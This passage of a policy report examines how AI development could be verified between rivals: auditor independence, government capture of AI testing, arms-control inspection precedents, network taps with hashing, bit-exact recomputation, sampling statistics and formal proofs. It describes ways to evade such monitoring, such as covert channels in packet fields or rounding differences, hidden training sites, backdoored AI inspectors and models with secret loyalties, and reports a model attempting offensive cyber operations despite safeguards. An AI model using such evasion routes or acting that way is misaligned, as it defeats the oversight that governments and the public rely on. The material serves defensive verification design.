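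Each company therefore hires its own auditor, who reports to a committee of that company's board. This is better than reporting to the executives whose work the auditor is checking, but committee members may still dislike a finding that delays a profitable product. Gujarat's auditors at least needed a certificate from the regulator and had to send it a copy of every report.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them. It could also agree to examine very little, and customers might mistake its favourable report for a general endorsement. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the auditors' work.

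Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain business if accreditation became compulsory. Patrick Sullivan, an auditor at A-LIGN, argues similarly in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would protect careful auditors from careless ones who undercut them. Sullivan has much the same commercial interest, but the prices in Gujarat suggest that the worry is justified, because a plant that wants a clean report has no reason to pay for real measurements.

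But accreditation alone would not solve the problem. Gujarat's auditors were accredited and still misreported when the plants chose and paid them. Of Desai's proposals, independent review is closest to something the experiment tested.

### How much an audit can rule out

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lowest level the auditor mostly takes the company's word, while at the highest the auditor assumes that the company may be lying and looks for evidence of it. Several of its many authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they too stand to benefit from demand for audits.

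| Level | What the auditor gets | What the audit can find | What it can miss | Estimated readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months of access to one system through its ordinary interface, with some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | Available |
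| 2, moderate | Months of deeper access, records of computing use, and interviews with staff | Negligence; selective reporting of favourable tests | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years of access to all models, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs if the computing records are good | The most sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 |
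| 4, very high | Continuous access for several independently selected teams, with short-notice inspections and hardware checks | Active attempts to deceive the auditors | Designed to leave no room for significant deception | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The dates for the top two levels depended on large investments beginning soon. Only level 4 would offer what they call "treaty-grade" confirmation. They think a very sceptical party would not rely on even a level 3 result where the stakes were very high. A company could therefore meet its December deadline with a level 1 audit, and a rival government would learn almost nothing about whether the company had a secret project.

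Their rules on independence cover much of what went wrong in Gujarat. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the company they audit. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. People moving between AI companies and audit firms would face a waiting period. An accreditation programme would certify auditors, and an "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government, could revoke their accreditation.

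That last body is modelled on the one that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since 2002. The American body decides who may audit, investigates auditors and fines them, but the companies still choose and pay their auditors. When Duflo and colleagues published their experiment in 2013, they knew of no reform enacted anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, which is probably the most important of their recommendations and the least developed.

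The proposal would also apply lighter independence rules at level 1 than at higher levels. That is risky, though it makes sense if a level 1 audit matters less. Auditors rely most heavily on what the company says at level 1, and an auditor who examines little can be lenient without leaving much evidence.

### Friends and rivals as auditors

Strict rules on independence would exclude many of the people who know enough to do the work. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR takes no money from frontier AI companies, and a spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation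 ended. AI companies and safety officials respond to complaints about such ties by saying that the field has always been small and that former lab employees are well suited to evaluating models.

They have a point about expertise. But by refusing company money, METR removes only one source of influence. An evaluator might still go easy on a friend or a future employer. Random assignment would help here too, if it excluded auditors with close personal ties and left enough others to choose from.

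Competitors acting as monitors are biased toward harshness. In September 2026 Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories could review each other's models, a larger version of lending monitors between rivals. A competitor would rarely be too lenient, but it could interpret every ambiguous rule strictly or threaten a bad report to win a concession. Duflo and colleagues describe the same danger with auditors, who could charge a plant as much as it would pay to avoid a bad report. They thought that assigned auditors on fixed fees had less opportunity for this, but a competitor would still gain from its rival's lost business even if its fee were fixed.

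It would therefore be safer for the rival to supply only the model. A third party would write the instructions and store the records, so that the accused company could have someone else repeat the check. The rival would still influence the result through the model it trained, but it couldn't invent a violation that nobody else could find.

### When the government is the interested party

A government that chooses the auditors may have an interest in what they find. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, consider who would check the US government's AI models for secret loyalties. Executive agencies have strong reasons to look for a model that secretly serves its developer or a foreign power, but much less reason to look for one that serves the president or the head of the agency. Yet according to Dillingham and colleagues, every institution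 now in a position to evaluate frontier models belongs to the executive branch, and their evaluations are classified.

The executive branch can also pressure the companies that build the models. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four of them. The Commerce Department controls export licences for chips, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can bring antitrust cases. Officials might not have to ask for a loyal model, because a company might build one if it expected that to win it a contract or a faster approval.

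Dillingham and colleagues cite no official who has asked for a secret loyalty. Their precedent is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation. An appeals court called that unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling because it found that the plaintiffs lacked standing, and it did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. The government used its power over an AI company openly in February 2026, when the Pentagon effectively blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. Anthropic's response shows that a company can refuse, at least when the demand is public enough for others to see the consequences of refusing.

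Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team to test the models that government offices use and report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. Until then, independent researchers could test the commercial versions, which many officials use too. Either arrangement would at least give the job to someone with a different interest. Besides legal independence, the congressional team would need access to weights and training data, because in Anthropic's auditing game the one team that failed to find the model's hidden aim could only query the model. Congress would have to secure that access, and a Congress led by the president's allies might not press very hard for it.

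The UK AI Security Institute evaluates frontier models, so the claim that only the executive branch can do the testing is a little too strong. The institute has no obvious reason to hide a model's loyalty to an American president. But it depends on American companies for access, and Britain may not want a quarrel with Washington.

### Who reads the reports

The US government's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. During 2026, control over its work moved towards the White House, and the public saw less of that work.

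The Brennan Center explains that an executive order in June told three other agencies (the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency) to set up a classified testing process. Later that month Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish its evaluations again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House, also complained that results were no longer appearing. In September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release the government's framework for reviewing frontier models, which was also confidential (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

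In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

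None of this shows that anyone has changed a test result. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help attackers. But when a government publishes neither its tests nor their results, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed or officials suppressed a failure.

Sharing the results with a second government might help. Khanna's letter quotes a test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, that the American centre ran jointly with its British counterpart. In that test, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Washington had little reason to hide that result, so a damaging finding about an American model would better test whether shared reports stay public.

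### Who inspects under arms treaties

States have usually dealt with the risk of capture by sending their own inspectors. Researchers at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre have catalogued 99 verification mechanisms in arms-control agreements from 1959 to 2015. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, reports that the parties to bilateral agreements inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms, or 95 percent. In multilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other in 53 percent of mechanisms, a body created by the treaty did the work in 26 percent, and an existing outside body did it in 21 percent.

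Mutual inspection suits two rivals because each government appoints, pays and instructs its own inspectors and reads their reports first. The other side can't quietly replace them with friendlier ones. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked what left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But outsiders have to believe one government or the other. A shared AI inspector would depart from this practice more than it may seem, because neither government would fully own it.

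The arrangement becomes impractical as more states join, because twenty states would need 190 separate pairings. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari add in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. International bodies ran only 21 percent of all mechanisms in the data but handled 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, which examine a suspected violation. Thirteen cases are too few for a firm rule. The 95 percent also partly reflects the habits of two superpowers, since several of the bilateral treaties are between Washington and Moscow.

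An international body can be captured too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that inspectors at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector hoping for such a job would have a reason not to offend the companies. A long waiting period before inspectors could take these jobs would weaken that incentive, but would also make it harder to recruit good inspectors.

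Powerful states can also protect their friends. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to request formal challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. This would help, but influence would shift to whoever set the threshold for "unusual".

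The accused also need protection. Across 128 agreements in the same Uppsala database, the power to monitor and the burden of compliance rise almost together, while the power to contest a finding lags behind both. Bilateral agreements tend to have strong inspections and heavy obligations, while multilateral ones tend to give members more opportunity to consult but weaker rights to inspect. A worldwide AI agency might therefore let every state file complaints while the few with the most computing power decided what counted as a violation.

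Counting a treaty's clauses also doesn't show which states bear the burden. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty looks fairly mild by that measure, but it required inspections of states without nuclear weapons and left the nuclear powers' arsenals largely uninspected. India called the treaty discriminatory, refused to join, and built a bomb. An AI treaty that required inspections only of weaker states could drive some of them to refuse to join and build their own AI.

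If the inspector is an AI, a right to contest its findings would have to include access to the evidence. A state that receives only a verdict and a confidence score has no evidence or reasoning to dispute. It would need to see the records behind the accusation and the inspector's instructions, and have someone it trusts repeat the check.

### Is a captured monitor worse than none?

Without monitors, governments and the public have to believe what AI companies report about themselves. Henry Papadatos of the research group SaferAI told Curi that the companies' voluntary disclosures were good but depended only on goodwill. Rival states would have even less information, and each might race because it assumed the other was racing. Power could then go to whichever company or government had the most capable AI, and nobody outside would know what it was doing.

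The harm a captured monitor does depends on who controls it and how much it can see. If a company captures a monitor that only counts chips and looks for large training runs, the result is close to having no monitor, except that people may believe its clean reports. A government that believes them might relax its own intelligence work. But the monitor gives the company little new power over anyone else.

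A government that captured a monitor reading nearly everything in its country's data centres could use it for mass surveillance, as critics of Plan A warn. It could also learn companies' secrets and punish unfriendly companies for violations it ignored in others. A captured monitor could well be worse than no monitor, particularly if the violation it was meant to prevent was small. But even a risky monitor may be justified to prevent a violation that might kill millions of people.

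Two governments that sign a treaty could reduce the danger by dividing control. Besides choosing the inspector by lot, they could pay for it from a fund that neither can cut off alone. Both would sign the instructions and receive each report at the same time. These measures would protect each government from the other, but they wouldn't protect citizens if the two governments acted together, so the monitor should also have access only to the information it needs.

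That limit will become harder to defend as algorithms improve. Once dangerous development no longer requires large training runs, governments will have a stronger case for reading everything else.

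## Evidence from network taps, hashes and recomputation

Even if two governments divide control of an AI inspector, both still have to trust the machine it runs on. They could avoid this by each checking the same evidence on its own computers. The most developed plan for doing so is *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya of MIRI. It is also called "Glass Perimeter", because glass fibre is almost the only equipment that both sides have to trust.

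The draft assumes a prover that would like to cheat but must not get caught. Such a prover has to escape detection every time, so the verifier only needs to check a random sample large enough to make cheating too risky.

### Why not build one machine that both sides trust?

Arms-control researchers have long tried to do this. An inspector can measure a sealed container's radiation to confirm that it holds a real nuclear warhead, but the measurement would also reveal secrets of the warhead's design. An information barrier protects those secrets by analysing the measurement and showing the inspector only whether the object passed.

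Cankaya's draft describes two such systems. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect completely, and it gave inspectors only a yes or no. TRIS used custom hardware only to analyse a compressed radiation spectrum in isolation. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, three decades of work on electronics that both sides could trust have produced only extremely simple chips.

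A manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical impurities in its transistors, without adding a circuit or altering the layout. Even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. No accepted method exists for proving that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities.

A computer that can rerun a large language model is far more complicated than a warhead detector, which does one job and produces a one-word result. Two rivals are therefore unlikely ever to agree on a shared computer, so the draft avoids shared electronics. Each side relies only on its own processors, and the two sides' equipment exchanges only light.

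### One request, from cable to verdict

Suppose the United States is the prover and China is the verifier, and a customer asks a model in an American data centre to summarise a contract.

1. The request arrives through an optical fibre. A passive splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, copies the light to a network tap, a device that records or fingerprints traffic. The tap also receives a copy of the model's answer on its way out.
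2. The tap, which China supplied, divides the traffic into groups of packets and computes a hash of each group. It runs no software and doesn't separate one customer's request from another's.
3. The hashes leave for China on another fibre. A second splitter gives the Americans a copy, and they compute the same hashes from their own record of the traffic. If the two sets match, the tap has sent only what it should.
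4. The United States keeps the traffic itself, with a list of which hashes belong to which requests.
5. Days or months later, China picks some of the hashes at random. It sends its choice into an audit room inside the data centre, over a link that carries signals in one direction only.
6. The United States has to produce the traffic behind those hashes, along with the model's weights and settings. The audit room contains at least three computers: one that each country trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each computes the hashes again. If the traffic is missing or its hash is wrong, the United States has failed the check.
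7. The computers run the model again on the same request and compare the result with the recorded answer. They also check whether the work complied with the treaty, which may take an AI inspector's judgement.
8. If the computers agree, a short verdict goes to both countries. When nothing is wrong, it can consist of just the hashes that China asked about.

China never sees the contract or the model's weights. The United States can't rewrite the record, because China holds the hashes before it decides which ones to check. China can also recheck old records with better software, so anyone cheating would have to anticipate what future software might find.

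The computers' verdicts have to match before any result leaves the room, so a rigged American computer couldn't clear a false record alone. But it could block a finding against the United States by disagreeing with the other two. That disagreement would trigger an investigation, so China is better protected against a false "no violation" verdict than against a long dispute.

### Who has to trust what

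| Part | Its job | Who has to trust it | What protects the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitters, one-way links and enclosures | Copy or block signals | Both | Either side can take samples to a laboratory |
| Guards, cameras and sensors | Prevent tampering and smuggled signals | Both | Mixed teams watch one another, and both sides test the sensors |
| Network tap | Hashes the traffic | Verifier | The prover recomputes every hash that leaves |
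| Outgoing gateway | Removes hidden signals from the light | Prover | The verifier's equipment compares the hashes before and after |
| Audit computers | Recompute the work and reach a verdict | Each side trusts its own | No verdict leaves unless they agree |
| Fast machine for recomputation | Runs the model again | Nobody | It never receives the recorded answer |

With the second row included, the trusted base is larger than the name "Glass Perimeter" suggests. Somebody has to control who enters the building, watch the cables and make sure no undeclared link bypasses the tap. The draft also doesn't settle how to install and power the equipment securely. Still, each country can check these things with its own people, as the United States did with its inspectors at Votkinsk.

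The tap also has to stop the prover from hiding messages in ordinary traffic. The sender can freely fill in some packet fields, such as port numbers, and can even encode messages in the gaps between packets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that overwrites the free fields with random numbers and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. If either country chose the random numbers, it could use them to send its own messages, so each country commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

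The prover has secrets to protect as well. A hash can't be reversed, but someone can guess its input and check whether the hashes match. If each hash covered a single token (a word or part of one), China could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and read the model's answers by comparing hashes. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip might guess up to about seven tokens of meaningful text within a month. Covering ten or more tokens with each hash would prevent this with little downside.

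The audit room is riskier for the prover, because China's computer there handles American model weights and customers' data. Smuggling out a one-terabyte model at a thousand bits a second would take about 250 years, but a useful research idea might fit into a few thousand bits. China could even leak data one bit at a time by having its computer return results that don't match the others', so the two countries would have to limit how many mismatches they tolerate. An audit room might need only three racks of equipment, which would be much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

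### A fast machine that nobody trusts

A country can secure its own audit computer only if the computer is simple. Running a large model quickly takes powerful AI chips, which are complex, and China might have to use American ones. The draft solves this by dividing the work between two machines. A small, trusted computer keeps the recorded answer and sends a fast, untrusted machine only the model, the request and the settings. The fast machine returns its result, and the small computer compares it with the record.

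Suppose someone has rigged the fast machine to cover for the United States. If the machine received the recorded answer, it could send that answer back. Without the recorded answer, it cannot determine which false result would match a false record. Guessing is hopeless for anything longer than a few words, so the machine can pass only by doing the calculation correctly.

This removes the need to trust the fast machine's arithmetic, but the machine could still create disputes by returning wrong results for honest records. The prover also supplies the inputs, and might try to hide the false answer among them for a rigged machine to find. The small computer therefore has to strictly control what it passes on.

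### Making the numbers match exactly

The comparison is only decisive if an honest recomputation gives exactly the recorded result. This is hard to achieve because the rounding that makes two training runs differ also affects inference. Different chips and software add numbers in different orders, and with rounding, the order can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit number format. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. But adding −65,504 and 1 first gives a total of 0, because the format can't represent −65,503 and rounds it back to −65,504.

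If an auditor ignores small differences, a cheat could use them to carry a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a tolerant check leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 AI chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faking hardware failures, by comparison, would leak only about a thousand bits a day.

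Fortunately, most of the variation isn't random. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated runs matched bit for bit when five things stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- the way the model was divided among chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests that the chip processed together.

Only the last of these changes while the system is running, and recording it requires one number per step. The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order.

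The auditor can recompute the work on different chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. Tested on part of a small language model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. Badash and colleagues independently reproduced large matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work in training and inference, and needed to know only which Nvidia chip had done them. China could therefore check American work on its own processors, though more slowly.

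The rounding can also serve as evidence. A prover might claim that a chip was processing eight requests when it was processing nine, one of them secret. The extra request would often change the last digits of the other eight results, though for some request lengths it would not change them.

So far the full imitation covers only Nvidia chips and one fairly simple type of model. Most frontier models use a "mixture of experts", in which only some parts of the network process each token. Cankaya found that several such models gave identical results when run twice and expects the imitation to work for them too.

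### How many checks are enough?

Suppose a fraction *f* of the records are false. A record chosen at random is honest with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* of them are all honest with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

To find out what a clean result rules out at 95 percent confidence, set (1 − *f*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and take logarithms. This gives *n* ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so

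*f* ≈ 3/*n*.

Three hundred clean checks rule out a false share of more than about 1 percent, and three thousand rule out more than about 0.1 percent.

Checking can take little computation because the formula doesn't include the size of the data centre. In an example by Cankaya, an auditor recomputes 3,200 requests a day and has a 96 percent chance of catching a prover that falsifies one record in a thousand. The arithmetic alone would occupy about three server processors, and imitating the chips would raise that to 30 or more. Ten times as many checks and much longer requests would take nearly 3,000 processors, which is still small beside a large data centre.

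### What sampling can't rule out

The formula gives an upper limit on the share of false records, so a large fleet could still produce many of them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* uses the example of a fleet of 200,000 AI chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. If 10,000 checks found no false records, up to 0.03 percent of the records could still be false, or about 5 million a day. Lowering that limit to 1,000 would take about 51 million checks a day.

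Random checks are more likely to catch repeated cheating than a single falsified request. If the prover falsified 170,000 requests every day, 10,000 daily checks would have about a 10 percent chance of exposing it on any one day and a 95 percent chance within a month. If it falsified a single request, the chance would be less than one in a million. Random checks therefore work well against a secret programme that has to run for months, but they would probably miss a single decisive act, as would spot checks on a monitor's verdicts.

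The formula also assumes that every check of a false record exposes it. If a check succeeds only with probability *q*, the chance that a given check finds a violation falls from *f* to *qf*, and the limit becomes

*f* ≈ 3/(*nq*).

With *q* = 0.1, three hundred clean checks rule out only a share of false records above about 10 percent. Comparing hashes should give a *q* very close to 1. An AI inspector that has to decide whether an answer helped with forbidden research might have a much lower *q*, and nobody would know exactly how low. Planted violations could provide an estimate, unless the inspector has a backdoor, in which case *q* could be zero for the records that matter.

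### Training

This method suits inference because the model stays fixed, so an auditor who has the weights can reproduce an answer from the text of the request. The auditor can also use it to catch secret training in a data centre that is supposed to do only inference. Training changes the weights, and the changed model's answers generally won't match a recomputation with the approved one.

But the taps only cover what passes through the cables. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device makes it hard to get the results of hidden computation out but doesn't directly prevent the computation itself. It also doesn't limit secret messages on the way in, since customers can type whatever they like.

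Besides accounting for the chips' time, the verifier can narrow the gap by filling a machine's memory with random data and demanding randomly chosen pieces of it within a very short time. A machine still storing a secret model wouldn't have room for all the data, and fetching the missing pieces from elsewhere would take too long. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* estimates that the check would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for built-in drives. The machines couldn't serve customers during the check.

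Checking permitted training is harder than checking inference. The chips in a training run exchange so much data that either the monitored perimeter has to enclose the whole cluster or the taps have to sample its internal network. Recomputing one step requires the model's complete state at that moment, which can be terabytes. Training software also more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order, so recomputation may not reproduce the result exactly. Repeatable alternatives exist, and the Chinese company DeepSeek already uses them, but Cankaya tested only inference.

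*ReplayAudit* (2026) takes a step in this direction by using sealed records to rerun selected intervals of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The auditor has to see the model's state, so rivals would have to do this work in an audit room.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their patterns of computation converge. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates huge numbers of trial answers, which is inference, and a separate computation then uses them to update its weights. A prover could generate the answers in a monitored data centre, where every answer would pass recomputation, and update the weights at a hidden site. The auditors would catch this only if they recognised that the answers were for training.

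### Chips that certify their own work

An attested chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running. If both countries believed these statements, they could skip much of the tapping and recomputation. But the verifier would have to trust everyone who designed the chip, manufactured it or had access to its key. China would need to be sure that no American company or agency had copied an American chip's key, since anyone with a copy could sign false statements.

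James Petrie and colleagues have proposed a more ambitious version called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). It would seal an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that certifies the chip's work. The second processor's design would be public, and inspectors could watch the factory make it. This is much better than taking a chip maker's word, but both countries would still have to trust the same processor, enclosure and factory, and arms-control researchers failed to produce shared electronics of this kind. Nobody can patch sabotage built into a chip once the chip is in use. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to verify a chip's design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique is sufficient against a highly capable attacker.

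New chips would also take years to roll out, whereas taps can be added to existing data centres. Relying on attestation alone would be risky, but it is useful as an extra layer because a cheat would have to forge the chip's attestations and make them match the recorded traffic.

### Data centres that nobody has declared

None of these methods can find a data centre that the prover never declared. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider finding undeclared data centres the part of verification most likely to fail as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power.

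A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, an automatic classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but none below. Intelligence agencies may do better than the classifier, but nobody had tried to hide the data centres in the test. Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberately concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out.

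Sales records help limit the problem. Of 20.2 million AI chips produced, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

How much this matters depends on the treaty's limit. Suppose each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A hidden site with 10,000 of them would pass the limit of 10^24 operations in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues in about three days. A thousand chips would take about a month, and the container with 100 would take about ten months. Two other proposals set the limit at 10^27 operations, which the 10,000-chip site would take about eight years to reach. Enforcing a low limit therefore depends on tracking nearly every chip. A high limit is much easier to enforce but permits much more powerful models.

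### Cost and progress

The target in Cankaya's draft is a system that costs less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. Storage shouldn't be an obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 AI chips would send out at most 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives to store that much data would cost about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices, or less than 1 percent of the cost of the data centre. They assume that every token is sent in its own message, so the real amount of data could be far smaller. Guards, enclosures and audit rooms would add costs that are hard to predict before anyone has built a complete system.

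Working software exists for exact recomputation, but much of the rest has only been designed. Cankaya and colleagues have not built their tap, and their simulation of part of it handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. Other researchers have built devices that clean traffic at that speed, so the harder task is probably to make one that can withstand a hostile government.

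Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. For now, the pilot uses a method that tolerates small numerical differences. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. A treaty would need many more tests like this, because a government that wanted to cheat could build a replica of the system, practise on it in secret, and attack the real one only with a method that had already worked.

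## Proofs that a simple program can check

Recomputation convinces China only if a computer China trusts repeats the American work, and that computer has to handle American secrets. If the United States could instead prove mathematically that its chips did the recorded work, China could check the proof at home with a program it wrote itself.

A proof can be much harder to find than to check. It takes some searching to find that 8,051 is 83 times 97, and so isn't prime, but anyone can check the multiplication, no matter who found the factors. A powerful AI model that nobody trusts can therefore search for proofs while a small fixed program checks them. If the model submits an invalid proof, the program rejects it, so nobody needs a second monitor to check the model.

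The method already works on a very large scale. Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took experts months to verify. In 2026, Claude wrote a computer-checkable version in 11 days, largely on its own, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). This version has 13 million lines, and nobody has to read them to know that the theorem follows.

### Inside a proof checker

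Claude wrote that proof in Lean. Lean and Rocq are proof assistants, which are programs for writing and checking formal proofs. The part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects a proof is called the kernel.

In the simplest kind of formal proof, each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. One rule allows "B" to be added if "A" and "if A then B" already appear in the proof. The checking program, called the kernel, goes through the proof line by line and rejects it if any line breaks the rules. Lean and Rocq use a richer language, but their kernels check proofs just as mechanically. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if AI models "hallucinate nonsense" when writing proofs, because the kernel will reject any invalid proof and force the model to try again.

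The trusted base is small, but it isn't empty:

- The kernel has to be correct. Kernels have had bugs that let false statements through, and an AI that searches hard for a proof might find such a bug instead. Since the rules are public, China and the United States can each write a kernel and accept only what passes both.
- The computer that runs the kernel has to work. Each country can use its own.
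- The axioms have to be acceptable, since anyone who can slip in a false one can prove anything. A proof assistant can list the axioms that a proof uses.
- The statement has to mean what its readers think it means. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line. A theorem about a monitoring device also has to describe the processor, the operating system and the rule that the device enforces, and people from both countries have to read all of it.

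### Proofs about the monitoring software

Cankaya's draft treats software as untrusted unless the country relying on it wrote it or can formally verify it, which means proving that it behaves as specified. Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for most software. Verifying the 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

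In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported a much larger project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). They started with 123 open-source libraries in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it crash. Such tests cover only the inputs that are run. Claude proved that 239 of the libraries' test programs would exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the earlier tests had missed.

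Comparing a few weeks with 20 person-years makes the progress look larger than it is. The seL4 proof shows that the system does what its specification requires. Proving that a library never crashes shows less, because that would be true even of a library that returned a blank answer to everything. A fairer comparison is with another result that OpenNET describes, in which Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a data compression format, follows the published standard.

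The no-crash proofs also hold only for programs that do one thing at a time, running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. They don't cover chips that behave differently from the model, or programs that leak secrets through their response times. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes choosing the right model and specification.

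These proofs are about the compiled program, so they cover anything a corrupt compiler like Thompson's might have inserted. This matters a lot between rivals. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes similar work on the type of processor found in most servers, and says one reason to prove things about compiled code is that fewer components have to be trusted.

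A treaty could first use such proofs on the program that controls what leaves the audit room. The theorem might be that, whatever the AI inspector outputs, the program sends only "violation" or "no violation", and always at a scheduled time. Both countries could read a theorem that short. Proving it would protect American secrets even from a malicious inspector, but wouldn't show that the inspector's verdict was right.

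### A warhead test that reveals nothing else

A proof about monitoring software can be public, but an ordinary proof about a data centre's work would reveal the work, just as the proof about 8,051 reveals its factors. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) applied the idea to the problem that information barriers were meant to solve, which is how to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design.

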